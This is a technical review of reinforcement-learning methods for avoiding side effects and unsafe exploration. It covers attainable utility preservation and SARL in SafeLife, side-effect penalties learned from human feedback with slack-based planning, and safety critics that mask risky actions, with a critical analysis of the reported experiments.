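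### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, brought a more careful penalty to SafeLife a few months before SARL. Attainable utility preservation, a relative of relative reachability, penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue other rewards:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \big|$$

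R is the task reward and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. Each Q_i is the action-value function for one of N *auxiliary rewards*, which the agent never has to pursue. If destroying a pattern makes an auxiliary reward easier or harder to earn than waiting would, the agent receives a penalty for the difference.

In earlier work on small grids, the agent learned values for many random auxiliary rewards. SafeLife has billions of states, so Turner and colleagues used only one. An agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress each view of the board into a single number. That number became the auxiliary reward, although it had no assigned meaning. The agent spent the next million steps learning the value function for this reward. The researchers then froze the value function and trained the task agent for 3.9 million steps, while slowly raising λ from 0.001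 to 0.1.

The baseline was an agent trained by PPO without a penalty. The agent with the penalty caused 28% as many side effects as the baseline on an easier version of the still building task, 63% as many on the ordinary still building task, and about 75% as many on an easier version of the still removing task. It also earned less reward than the baseline on the ordinary still building task. On building boards with spawners, it caused 39% as many side effects and earned 111% of the baseline's reward.

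These figures come from the boards the agents had trained on, usually eight per run, so they are weak evidence of performance on new boards. They also varied between runs. When the researchers tested different settings on the easier building task, the default settings left just over half of the side effects. On the removing task and the ordinary still building task, a version of the starting-state penalty prevented more damage but earned less reward. When λ rose too far, the agent stopped moving.

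Turner and colleagues trained the penalty's value function for each task instead of reusing it. For the building boards with spawners, they trained it on those boards and on the easier still boards. The function does not treat blue squares or red cells as goals, so a designer could try moving it from building to removing, but Turner and colleagues did not try this. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of the penalty for language-model agents but allows other scores, such as ratings from smaller models, to replace the value functions.

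### A second agent that only avoids side effects

Miret and colleagues trained two agents, a task agent and a *safe agent*. The safe agent has no goals on the board. Its only reward is the step-by-step side-effect signal that SafeLife can produce during training, the same signal that Wainwright and Eckersley had subtracted from the task reward. The task agent then learns to earn its own reward while acting somewhat like the safe agent.

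They wrote this as a *loss*, a number that training tries to make as small as possible:

$$F = L_{\text{task}}(\pi_A) + \beta \cdot D(\pi_A, \pi_Z)$$

Here π_A is the task agent's policy and π_Z is the safe agent's. The first term is the usual PPO loss, which falls as the task agent becomes more likely to choose actions that lead to higher reward. D measures how much the two agents' action probabilities differ, and β is the penalty strength.

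In SARL, the separate side-effect parameters are a complete second policy, the safe agent. Training penalizes the task agent when its policy differs from the safe agent's, regardless of what then happens on the board. After training, the task agent acts without the safe agent.

### Measuring the distance between two policies

One of the two distances Miret and colleagues tried was the Jensen–Shannon distance. It builds on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one set of probabilities q stands in for another set p:

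$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \log \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

This grows without limit if q gives almost no chance to an action that p favours, and it changes if p and q swap places. The Jensen–Shannon distance avoids both problems by comparing each policy with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

$$D_{JS}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(q \,\|\, m)$$

It is 0 when the policies agree and never more than log 2, or about 0.69.

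For example, suppose a task agent stands beside a green pattern and has only three actions: destroy a cell, move north, or do nothing. It gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The safe agent gives 0.02 to destroying the cell and 0.49 to each of the others. The distance is 0.38. If the task agent swaps its probabilities for destroying the cell and moving north, the distance drops to 0.10. Training therefore pushes it to walk around the pattern.

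The Jensen–Shannon distance treats actions as unrelated labels, so it can't account for two different sequences of moves leading to the same place. The other distance, from *Learning to Score Behaviors for Guided Policy Optimization* (2019), can. Pacchiano, Parker-Holder and colleagues pointed out in that paper that policies may act alike from moment to moment and still end up doing very different things.

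Pacchiano and colleagues summarise behaviour as points, such as the place where the agent finished, or a state together with the agent's action probabilities there. Each policy produces a distribution of points, and the *Wasserstein distance* between two policies is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. SafeLife's earth-mover score applies the same idea to green cells.

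Finding the cheapest way to move the points directly takes a lot of computation. Pacchiano and colleagues instead learn two scoring functions, f for the first policy and g for the second, which make this difference in average score as large as possible:

$$W \approx \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_A}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_Z}[g(y)], \qquad f(x) - g(y) \le C(x,y)$$

C(x, y) is the cost of moving a point from x to y, and the condition keeps the difference from exceeding that cost. In practice the condition is enforced only approximately, which makes the functions easier to train. The trained functions give high scores to behaviour that is common under the task agent's policy and rare under the safe agent's. Miret and colleagues adopted this method because the Jensen–Shannon distance does not always provide a usable gradient, the slope that training follows. They did not specify which summary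 of behaviour or which cost function they used.

### Training together and reusing the safe agent

When both agents start from scratch, training repeats three steps:

1. The task agent plays a batch of moves on its boards and collects task rewards, while the safe agent plays on boards of its own.
2. The program computes the PPO loss for the task agent, adds β times the distance between the two policies, and adjusts the task agent's parameters.
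3. The safe agent plays another batch, and the program adjusts its parameters using only the side-effect signal.

The paper is unclear about which states the safe agent receives. In its diagram, both agents receive the same state and the safe agent suggests what it would do there, but in the pseudocode, the safe agent's probabilities come from states on its own boards. The task agent could learn from the safe agent that destroying a particular cell is dangerous only if both receive the same state. Otherwise, it would mostly learn how often a cautious agent moves, builds or waits in general.

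In the zero-shot version, the researchers reuse a safe agent from an earlier run and skip the third step. The task agent still learns its new task, but the safe agent's parameters stay fixed, and the new task doesn't have to supply a side-effect signal. Miret and colleagues suggested that a designer could train a safe agent once, usually on the simplest task, and use it for any later task in the same environment. This closely matches the division of labour Amodei and colleagues had in mind.

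### Where reuse worked and where it fell behind

Miret and colleagues tested building and removing tasks, each on still and changing boards. They took safe agents from the two still-board tasks and used each agent on the other still-board task. For each changing-board task, they deliberately chose the agent whose training differed most from it, so both the type of task and the board's behaviour were new to the agent.

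The researchers tested every task agent on 100 boards outside its training set, once every 100,000 steps, and kept the version with the shortest average episode. They compared zero-shot agents with SARL agents trained from scratch and with agents that had SafeLife's ordinary penalty subtracted from their reward. They reported episode length, the share of possible reward, and SafeLife's post-episode side-effect score.

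| New task | Safe agent's training | Zero-shot compared with SARL from scratch | SARL compared with the ordinary penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing, still | Building, still | About the same | Same length, slightly more reward, slightly more side effects |
| Building, still | Removing, still | About the same | Similar reward and side effects, slightly shorter episodes with Jensen–Shannon |
| Removing, changing | Building, still | About the same | Shorter episodes and more reward |
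| Building, changing | Removing, still | Longer episodes, slightly less reward | Zero-shot about the same, from scratch somewhat better on length and reward |

Reusing the safe agent worked as well as training a new one on three of the four tasks. It did worse on building with a changing board, where it was no better than the ordinary penalty. That task had both a new goal and a new kind of board, so it's unclear which caused the drop. Moving the safe agent from building on a still board to building on a changing one would have isolated the effect of the board.

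The training task may partly explain the poor result. A safe agent trained only on removing boards has never seen a blue square, and its training penalises any new cell as a change. This is the omelette problem again, because the building task requires the agent to create cells, which counted as damage in training. But the same kind of safe agent did well enough on still building boards, so this can't be the full explanation.

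On changing boards with the removing task, the agent with the ordinary penalty failed to learn the task, while every SARL agent learned it. Noise in the reward may explain the difference. Yellow cells add random penalties to the reward of an agent with the ordinary penalty. A SARL task agent is rewarded only for the task, and a safe agent trained on still boards was never penalized for a yellow cell. The agent with the ordinary penalty caused very little damage on these boards because it did so little.

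### How far the safe agent really travelled

Miret and colleagues concluded that their method extracts a notion of safety that doesn't depend on the task. This conclusion has some support, since they used the same safe agent parameters for building and removing, which call for opposite actions. They also kept β at 0.005 for all four zero-shot tasks, even though SafeLife awards three points for building a cell and one for removing a cell. Krakovna and colleagues, by contrast, had to search for a new penalty strength in each grid.

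The tasks were still similar. They all had the same nine actions, the same Game of Life rules and the same kinds of cells, and one program generated them all. This kind of transfer matches the example of the painting robot and the cleaning robot in one house, not the example of the factory robot.

The safe agent learned from a hand-written signal that treats any change to a cell as bad, so it also didn't discover for itself what counts as a side effect. The signal was separate from the post-episode score used for testing, so the researchers followed SafeLife's rule against training on the test. But to repeat the method in a real house, a designer would first need a machine that can report unwanted changes at every step, at least for the first task. The agent carried over a learned response to a hand-written penalty. The hope in the 2016 paper was to avoid writing that penalty by hand.

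The choice of policies also makes the results look better. Picking the version with the shortest episodes on the 100 test boards and reporting its results on those same boards overstates how quickly it would finish new ones. This does not obviously improve the side-effect score, since faster agents may cause more side effects. Miret and colleagues also reported runs that "in our best judgement" gave the best balance of task performance and safety. They acknowledged that the results depend strongly on the penalty strength, and that an agent with few side effects may simply be doing little.

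The groups also differed in β, which was 0.01 for SARL agents trained from scratch, twice the value for the zero-shot agents. If the two groups did equally well, the reused safe agent might have been just as informative, or the safe agents might have had too little influence in either group for the swap to matter. The paper plots the results as curves with error bands but gives no table of final values, so readers can judge small differences only by eye.

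### Safety or mere caution

The written results don't report fewer side effects with SARL than with the ordinary penalty on any of the four tasks. The paper claims that SARL matches that penalty while being reusable. The listed experiments don't include an agent with no penalty, so they can't establish that the safe agent prevented any damage. Turner and colleagues had included such an agent in their own SafeLife experiments. With β at 0.005, the Jensen–Shannon distance can add at most about 0.0035 to the loss. That might be enough to change the task agent's behaviour, depending on the size of the other terms, and running the same agent with β at zero would show whether it is.

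Even if the damage did fall, the safe agent might only have taught the task agent to do less. In the example with three actions, suppose the safe agent is purely passive and gives 0.96 to doing nothing and 0.02 to each of the other actions. The Jensen–Shannon distances are then as follows:

| What the task agent does with probability 0.8 | Safe agent that avoids only the damage | Passive safe agent |
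|---|---|---|
| Destroys a green cell | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Moves north | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Does nothing | 0.10 | 0.03 |

A safe agent that always does nothing gives a harmless step north the same penalty as destroying a green cell. It contains no information about what is fragile, yet it would transfer perfectly to any task in which doing nothing is possible. Successful zero-shot reuse is therefore weak evidence that the safe agent has learned anything about harm.

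The real safe agents may not have been this passive. On a still board, the starting-state penalty doesn't penalize walking across empty squares, so walking scores as well as standing still. PPO also gives a small bonus for keeping actions varied, which should encourage the safe agent to wander. The most likely result is an agent that moves freely and rarely creates or destroys cells. But a designer could write that rule in one line, without any training, and it discourages the actions that building and removing require.

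A useful experiment would compare three references in the safe agent's role: the trained safe agent, a policy that always does nothing, and a hand-written policy that walks at random without touching any cells. Each would need testing at several values of β, because a single value could make one of them look too strict or too weak. If the trained safe agent led to less damage than both of the others at the same level of task reward, it would have to have learned something about which cells matter. Miret and colleagues recommended mapping the trade-off between task reward and damage in later work.

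A single number that mixes the measures can help to expose passivity, though it depends on how much weight each part gets. Partnership on AI's *SafeLife*, a guide to submitting agents for scoring, uses this formula:

$$\text{score} = 75\,(\text{reward}) + 25\left(1 - \frac{\text{length}}{1000}\right) - 200\,(\text{side effects})$$

An agent that never acts scores zero, and a perfect agent scores nearly 100. Applying the formula to Wainwright and Eckersley's averages gives the agents on the still removing task scores of 26, 36 and 31 at penalty strengths of 0, 1 and 2. The agents on the still building task score −21, −5 and −5, so under this weighting all three do worse than an agent that never acts.

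SafeLife's navigation task would test the safe agent's knowledge more directly. The agent has to reach an exit through fragile green patterns or robust yellow ones. Walking through green does lasting damage, whereas yellow soon grows back. The agent must take one route or the other, and both consist of ordinary steps, so a passive safe agent would give no reason to prefer yellow. Neither would a rule against creating or destroying cells. Miret and colleagues did not include this task among their four. It would be a hard test, because their safe agents had trained on still boards and would never have seen a yellow pattern recover.

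## Side-effect penalties learned from human feedback

The safe agent in SafeLife learned from a hand-written signal that counted every changed cell as damage. People could supply better information, since they know that dirt matters on a rug but hardly matters in a garage. In *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (2020), Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein proposed that a robot already at work should learn a penalty from its users' responses, which provide the labels missing from the 2016 suggestion.

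Their example is a robot that pushes a box across a room by the fastest route and dirties a rug on the way. Its designer described everything the robot needed to push the box but left out rugs, so the robot starts with no information about side effects. The method covers effects that are unwelcome but not dangerous, that appear immediately after an action, and that don't stop the robot from finishing. It would not cover leaving a door open and the wind later breaking a vase.

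### From responses to a penalty

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, compared four kinds of human response:

- *Exact penalties.* The robot picks a state and an action at random, and the person says how bad the result would be. Few people could do this reliably.
- *Approval.* The person accepts or rejects a randomly chosen action. A strict reviewer rejects every side effect, and a lenient one rejects only severe ones.
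- *Corrections.* The person watches the robot work, stops it at a bad action and names a better one. The robot then treats every other action in that state as unacceptable.
- *Demonstrations.* The person does the whole task. Wherever the person acts differently from the robot's own plan, the robot marks its planned action as harmful.

The last three types of feedback don't indicate how severe a side effect is, so every rejected action gets the same fixed penalty. Corrections and demonstrations can also exaggerate the harm. For example, someone who walks to the left of a table doesn't necessarily mean that walking to the right would damage anything.

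The robot next fits a *random forest*, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict the penalty from a few features. For the box, the features are whether the robot is pushing it and what surface it is on. The model can then predict the penalty for squares that nobody has labelled.

### Planning with an allowed loss

The robot doesn't subtract this penalty from its task reward. It puts the task first, and reduces side effects only as far as an allowed loss of task reward, the *slack* δ, permits:

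$$\min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{total predicted penalty}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^*_{\text{task}}(s_0) - V^\pi_{\text{task}}(s_0) \le \delta$$

V*_task(s₀) is the best expected task reward from the starting state, and the other value is what policy π earns. An algorithm finds the smallest slack that avoids side effects altogether by planning the task twice, the second time with all harmful actions forbidden, and taking the difference between the two plans' values. If the straight route takes 10 steps and the way around the rug takes 13, the slack is 3. With a slack of 2, the robot would cross the rug however large the penalty was, so Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, considered the method unsuitable for dangerous effects.

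Slack would help move a penalty to a new task. In the room with the box and the lamp, a penalty strength of 3 protected the vase only in the box task. A fixed slack fails in the same way, because going around the vase loses the robot 2 points in the box task and 4 in the lamp task. But the robot can make the same two plans for the lamp task and calculate the slack of 4 without asking people anything new. The learned penalty could therefore move to the lamp task without the trade-off from the box task.

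The user might still dislike the result, because the algorithm will use all the slack for even a tiny reduction in damage. It would accept a detour ten times as long to spare the rug. Saisubramanian and colleagues expected many users to prefer some dirt on the rug to such a detour, and let them override the slack value.

### Tests with boxes and puddles

The researchers tested the method on 15-by-15 grids, with a program standing in for the person. In one domain, a robot pushed a box over surfaces it could dirty. In the other, a car could drive fast through puddles, which counted as a severe side effect if the splash happened near a pedestrian. The penalty was 10 for a severe side effect and 5 for a mild one.

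Corrections reduced the damage with the fewest responses. Exact penalties and strict approval greatly reduced it with 500 responses. Lenient approval provided no information about mild effects, and demonstrations didn't always help, even when there were more of them. Strict approval did worse when the box couldn't avoid dirtying a surface, because giving every rejected action the same penalty doesn't show which surface matters less.

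Saisubramanian and colleagues also tested a weighted penalty, adapted from relative reachability, with β at 0.8. It did poorly with a learned model of the side effects, regardless of the number of queries. With a perfect model it did much better, and sometimes matched an agent with complete information. A weighted sum may therefore be more sensitive to errors in a learned penalty than planning with slack is, although the comparison required changing the older method.

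### Choosing which question to ask

Each kind of response takes a different amount of effort from the person and leaves out different information. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) lets the robot choose both where to ask and how. Anand and colleagues (2026) expanded the work under the same title and added a study with a real robot arm.

The robot first groups states with similar features. In each round, it asks more questions in the groups where recent answers contradicted its predictions. It then picks the feedback format f with the highest score:

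$$\frac{\psi(f)}{V_f \, C(f)} + \sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n_f + \epsilon}}$$

Here ψ(f) is the chance that the person will answer in format f, and C(f) is the effort that answering takes. V_f is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's answers and the model's predictions after training on them. A low value means that the model has learned the answers (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024, *Adaptive Feedback Selection for Learning to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, an earlier workshop version). The second term favours formats that the robot has rarely used. In it, t is the round number, n_f is the number of answers received in format f, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

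For each state, the 2026 version compares only the share of actions at each level of severity, so it can miss errors about which actions are severe. Suppose the person says that moving east is severe and the other three moves are safe, while the model predicts that only moving west is severe. Both have one severe action in four, so the divergence is zero. The robot could then stop asking questions while still avoiding west instead of east.

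The robot could ask for approvals or corrections, with or without a severity rating, for a choice between two actions, or for a demonstration of one safe action. The 2024 version also used recordings of where people looked. A random forest classified each action as harmless, mild or severe, and the researchers set the penalties for these at 0, 5 and 10. They also dropped the slack and had the robot add task costs and penalties with equal weight, which brings back a fixed penalty strength.

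The 2024 experiments covered four simulated domains:

| Domain | Side effect | Features used for the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Driving on grass (mild) or on grass with a puddle (severe) | Surface, puddle |
| Vase | Breaking a vase on carpet (mild) or on a hard floor (severe) | Vase, carpet |
| Push | Pushing an unwrapped box through a hazard zone | Box, wrapping, hazard |
| Atari Freeway | A car hits the chicken that the agent controls (severe) | Positions of the chicken and nearby cars |

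Freeway is an odd choice, because a collision sends the chicken backwards and so hurts the task directly.

Anand and Saisubramanian compared their adaptive method with six others. One agent had no penalty and another had the true penalty. Three chose the feedback format differently: one picked the format that took the person the least effort, one picked the format most likely to get an answer, and one used *reward inference*, a 2023 method that estimates how reliable a person's feedback is. The last agent used the adaptive method but asked about random states. The adaptive method incurred penalties similar to or lower than those of the other learning methods, though the paper shows these results only as curves.

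It was less impressive on task cost. Anand and colleagues gave these averages in 2026 for three of the domains, with a query budget of 400:

| Agent | Navigation | Vase | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 36.1 | 36.0 | 39.8 |
| True penalty | 51.4 | 54.5 | 44.6 |
| Reward inference | 40.1 | 37.4 | 42.2 |
| Adaptive method | 64.8 | 52.7 | 48.3 |

They concluded that the method doesn't substantially affect task performance, but the adaptive agent's costs were 79%, 46% and 21% higher than those of the agent with no penalty. In navigation, its costs were also 26% higher than those of the agent with the true penalty, so some of its caution was unnecessary. All three increases over the agent with no penalty would have exceeded the 15% slack that Saisubramanian and colleagues used in 2022 for boxes that could not avoid every dirty surface.

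### Thirty people and a robot arm

For the physical test, the arm carried a plush toy and a rigid white box to separate bins, past obstacles of varying fragility. Hitting a fragile obstacle was a severe side effect with the box but a mild one with the toy. Hitting a sturdy obstacle with the box was also mild. Thirty people each trained the arm under four conditions, by answering questions on a screen or moving the arm by hand.

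| How the robot chose its questions | Average penalty (standard error) | Workload, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive states and formats | 3.83 (1.21) | 2.34 |
| Reward inference | 5.00 (0.00) | 2.64 |
| Adaptive states, demonstrations only | 10.50 (0.37) | 2.56 |
| Random states, adaptive formats | 11.55 (1.57) | 2.26 |

Choosing both the states and the formats clearly helped, since removing either choice more than doubled the penalty. The advantage over reward inference is less certain because, at 1.17, it is slightly smaller than the standard error of the adaptive result. The workloads of these two methods also did not differ statistically significantly.

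### Unlabelled states and new tasks

These experiments tested whether a penalty extends to unlabelled states in the same task. The features make this fairly easy. Anand and Saisubramanian noted that the vase domain has only three valid combinations of features (no vase, a vase on carpet, and a vase on a hard floor). With four moves, the model has twelve cases to learn. All vases on carpet have the same features, so an answer about one applies to the rest.

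None of these experiments tested whether a learned penalty carries over to a new task. In 2022, Saisubramanian and colleagues varied the position of the box and the dirty surfaces across five layouts, but they didn't report learning a penalty in one layout and using it in another. In the 2024 and 2026 papers, the agents learned and used their penalties on the same task, and so did the arm. Other follow-up papers added more robots rather than more tasks. *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) kept the slack and the human feedback but applied them to damage that arises when robots interact. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) describes a way to divide a shared penalty among robots according to how much each contributed.

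The choice of features limits both kinds of generalisation. Suppose people label 60 pushes of a box in one room. Twelve are on the rug and get a penalty of 10, and the other 48 get 0. The straight route takes 10 pushes, three of them on the rug, and the way around takes 13. The designer could give the model any of three sets of features:

| Features | Unlabelled square of the same rug | New goal in the same room | After someone moves the rug |
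|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing, position in the room | Probably right near labelled squares | Right where the labels cover the new route | Protects bare floor and ignores the rug |
| Pushing, type of surface | Right | Right | Right |
| Pushing only | Predicts 2 | Predicts 2 everywhere | Predicts 2 everywhere |

If position is a feature, the learned penalty is specific to the rug in one room. If pushing is the only feature, the best the model can do is predict the average penalty of 2 per push. It then predicts a penalty of 20 for the straight route and 26 for the detour, so the robot crosses the rug to minimize the penalty. More labels would not help. When Saisubramanian and colleagues removed the surface type from the features in an experiment, their robot likewise became worse at avoiding damage.

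The surface type works well here because a designer already knew that surfaces matter. Even so, the model has no examples of a penalty without pushing a box, such as one for carrying a dripping mop across the rug. The robot arm has a similar limitation. Its state description has one entry for the toy and one for the white box. If it carried a glass jug, both entries would be zero, just as they are when the gripper is empty, which the labels treat as safe.

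A system used in new surroundings can also cause harms that earlier users had no reason to label. In their 2020 overview, Saisubramanian and colleagues described a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor. The problem emerged only after the product reached Asia, and feedback from homes where everyone sleeps in a bed would not have prevented it.

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, listed dependence on features as a drawback of learning from feedback, and suggested that the user change the room instead. A protective sheet over the rug prevents damage from the box on any route, even if the robot has no feature for rugs. In the 2022 box-pushing tests, a simulated user who had seen at most five runs could choose a change that prevented the damage. The sheet would also protect that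 rug during later box-pushing tasks, but the robot would learn nothing it could use in another house. Saisubramanian and colleagues also warned that a permanent change might obstruct a robot's future tasks.

*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) treats people's changes to a robot's surroundings as feedback. In earlier methods for learning from physical corrections, people pushed the robot, and in this one they can also move the objects around it. For example, someone who slides a vase out of the robot's way protects the vase and gives the robot information for learning its reward.

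## A failure predictor trained on one robot task and carried to another

The penalties that robots learned from human feedback did not carry over to other tasks. In October 2020, the month of the SafeLife experiment, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues described a failure predictor that did, in *Learning to be Safe*. They trained a *safety critic*, a value function that estimates whether an action will soon lead to failure, on one robot task. The robot then used the critic to rule out risky actions while it learned a harder task.

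It is easy to see that a robot has fallen, but hard to list in advance every movement that will make it fall. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore asked the designer only for a yes-or-no label, I(s), which is 1 in a failed state and 0 otherwise. A failure ends the episode.

Training has two phases. In the first, the robot practises an easier task in a place where failures are tolerable, such as a simulator, and learns both a policy and the safety critic. In the second, it takes both to the new task, where it still learns by trial and error, but the critic should keep most of its errors from causing falls.

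### The discounted chance of failure

The safety critic obeys a recursive equation:

$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = I(s) + (1 - I(s))\,\gamma_{\text{safe}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\big]$$

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy picks there. If the robot has already failed, the value is 1. Otherwise, it is the average value one step later, multiplied by the discount factor γ_safe, which was 0.7 in most of the experiments. At 0.7, an action certain to cause a fall on the next step has a value of 0.7, and one certain to cause a fall in three steps has a value of 0.34. A neural network learns these values from recorded steps, so a fall gradually raises the values of the actions that led to it.

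The discount makes the critic give little weight to failures more than a few steps away. Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, proved for a similar function that discounting has the same effect as ending the episode at random, with a fixed chance after each step. With a discount of 0.7, such an episode lasts a little over two more steps on average. Srinivasan and colleagues' default limit on the critic's value was 0.1. A robot certain to fall in seven steps scores 0.08, and one with a 4% chance of falling on every step scores 0.085. Both are within the limit, although the second robot will probably fall within 20 steps. Walking episodes in the experiments could last 500 steps.

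### Blocking risky actions

The robot may take only actions whose value is no higher than a threshold ε:

$$\bar{\pi}(a \mid s) \propto \begin{cases} \pi(a \mid s) & \text{if } Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) \le \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The rule, called *masking*, sets the policy's probability for every risky action to zero and scales up the others until they sum to 1.

For example, a walking robot might have a 20% chance of falling on the next step if it takes a long stride, 4% if it takes a normal stride, and 0% if it crouches. If the robot stays upright and acts carefully afterwards, the critic's average value on the next step is 0.05. The value of the long stride is then 0.7 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05), or about 0.17.

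| Action | Probability before masking | Value if careful afterwards | Probability after masking at ε = 0.1 | Value if careless afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long stride | 0.6 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Normal stride | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Crouch | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.28 |

At a threshold of 0.2, the robot could take any of the three actions. At 0.05 it could only crouch, so it would be safe but not walk. If no sampled action is within the threshold, the robot takes the one with the lowest value. In the experiments, such actions usually steadied the robot but limited its reward for the rest of the episode.

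The threshold doesn't depend on the units of the task reward, unlike the penalty strength in the room with the box and the lamp. Doubling every task reward doesn't change which actions a given critic and threshold allow. Srinivasan and colleagues also penalised the policy for proposing actions that the critic scored above the threshold, but their algorithm adjusted the strength of this penalty during training.

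### Learning from careful behaviour

The critic's scores depend on whose behaviour it learns from, as the last column of the table shows. Early in training, the robot acts almost at random, so many of its careful steps come shortly before careless ones. If the average value after a step is 0.4 instead of 0.05, even crouching scores 0.28. A critic trained on this experience would block all three actions, although crouching is safe if the robot acts carefully afterwards.

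The critic still needs examples of failure, so the designer can't simply train it on data from a cautious robot. Srinivasan and colleagues collected its training data from the policy that the critic already constrains, so what follows a safe action is usually safe too. During the first phase, they also chose actions just below the threshold, which were the most informative about the boundary between safe and unsafe.

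They departed from this principle when computing the right-hand side of the recursive equation, where they drew the next action a′ from the unconstrained policy. Early in training, the critic was so pessimistic that constraining the policy would have ruled out most of the safe actions that earned reward.

They proved that, under certain conditions, every policy the robot tries in the second phase keeps its discounted chance of failure below the threshold. One condition is that the critic is exactly right. Another is that the first phase covered every state and action the robot will meet in the second, which is hard to satisfy when the task is new. They did not assume either condition in the experiments.

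### Three simulated tests

| Domain | Failure | First task | New task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D navigation | Falling into lava | Reach a fixed goal by a narrow bridge or a longer way around | The paper states no change |
| Four-legged walking | Falling over | Walk at 0.3 metres per second | Walk at 0.4 metres per second, or with 25% more foot friction |
| Five-fingered hand | Dropping a cube | Turn the cube by a quarter turn | Turn it by an additional eighth |

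The main comparison was with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that encourages varied actions. It went through the same two phases without a safety critic. The other four methods were designed to limit risk:

- *Worst-cases policy gradients* optimises the predicted outcome in bad cases.
- *Ensemble soft actor-critic* uses several value functions to make a cautious estimate of future reward.
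- *Constrained policy optimisation* limits the expected cost of failures.
- *Risk-sensitive Q-learning* puts the estimated risk into the reward objective. The researchers gave it the policy and the risk estimates from their own method.

The last version is closest to the 2016 proposal because it uses the learned risk as a penalty. Srinivasan and colleagues plotted the results but did not discuss how it compared with masking.

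With the safety critic, the navigating agent fell in 1% of episodes while learning, and the walking robot fell in about 5%, about a third as often as without the critic. The hand dropped the cube less often with the critic than with any other method, but the standard algorithm became better at turning the cube. Srinivasan and colleagues concluded that the critic can be overly cautious.

The critic also made learning faster and steadier. The standard algorithm's performance dropped sharply whenever it tried an unsafe policy, because a fall ended the episode and any further reward. The robot with the critic spent more of its training upright. In navigation, the threshold controlled how much risk the agent took. The agent went around the lava at 0.05 and took the bridge at 0.2.

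These results don't show how much of the benefit came from reusing the critic, because the researchers reused the policy too. Every method started the second phase with a policy from the first, but the researchers' method had learned its policy with risky actions blocked. Only the risk-sensitive method, which started from the same policy, shared this advantage. The robot may have walked more carefully from the start because of that policy. Running the second phase from the same policy without the critic would test this.

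### Dangerous states and dangerous actions

*Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) gives a reason for that check. Masking works only if the critic can distinguish risky actions from safe ones in the same state. A critic that only detects dangerous states would give every action there about the same value, so the robot would have to choose almost at random.

Bolla studied simulated robot arms whose policies take camera images and a written instruction as input. At each decision, a policy proposed 16 short sequences of movements, and a simulator determined which would be unsafe. He trained critics to predict the simulator's results and measured how often they rated a random unsafe case as riskier than a random safe one, where guessing would give 0.5.

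When Bolla pooled cases from all states, the critics scored between 0.78 and 0.86. One critic received only the state, not the proposed movements, and did as well as any of the others. Among the 16 proposals in a single state, the critics that received the movements scored only 0.55 to 0.56. When the simulator itself was used as the predictor instead, blocking unsafe proposals and adding a simple retreat movement raised the share of safe episodes from 70.5% to 94% on one set of tasks.

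His critics had little to learn from, because only 1,641 of 46,202 training decisions included both safe and unsafe movements. Srinivasan and colleagues sought out borderline actions, so their critic may have ranked actions better, but they did not report testing this.

### Known failures and unwanted side effects

The safety critic is similar in form to what Amodei and colleagues suggested. It has its own parameters, and the designer can keep it when the task reward changes. The published procedure does not update the critic in the second phase, so its reuse is zero-shot. However, the paper also describes a safety layer that can adapt alongside the policy.

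The new tasks closely resembled the old ones. The same robot walked a third faster or with feet that gripped better, and the same hand turned the same cube further. The first phase also included tuning the threshold and the discount, because tuning them on the new task would have caused failures.

The critic learned to predict when a failure was coming, using Srinivasan and colleagues' exact definition of failure. Its training didn't indicate which other changes to the surroundings would be harmful. If the hand knocked a vase off the table while turning the cube, the failure label would stay at 0. The designer could add broken vases to the label, but would then also have to think of the electrical socket and the walls. Later methods try to infer constraints from demonstrations, without failure labels.

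In their 2016 paper, Amodei and colleagues treated side effects and *safe exploration* as separate problems. Side effects come from an incomplete objective, so even an agent that has finished learning will cause them. Safe exploration concerns harmful experiments during learning, such as putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Srinivasan and colleagues worked on safe exploration and did not cite the 2016 paper.

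The difference limits how much the results can support the 2016 suggestion. A fall ends the walking task, so a robot that learns to walk well has to learn not to fall. Avoiding failures and earning reward mostly go together there, which helps explain why the safer robot also learned faster. In the box task, however, breaking the vase saves two steps. A side-effect penalty has to work against the task reward, and a test with falls hardly measures whether it can.

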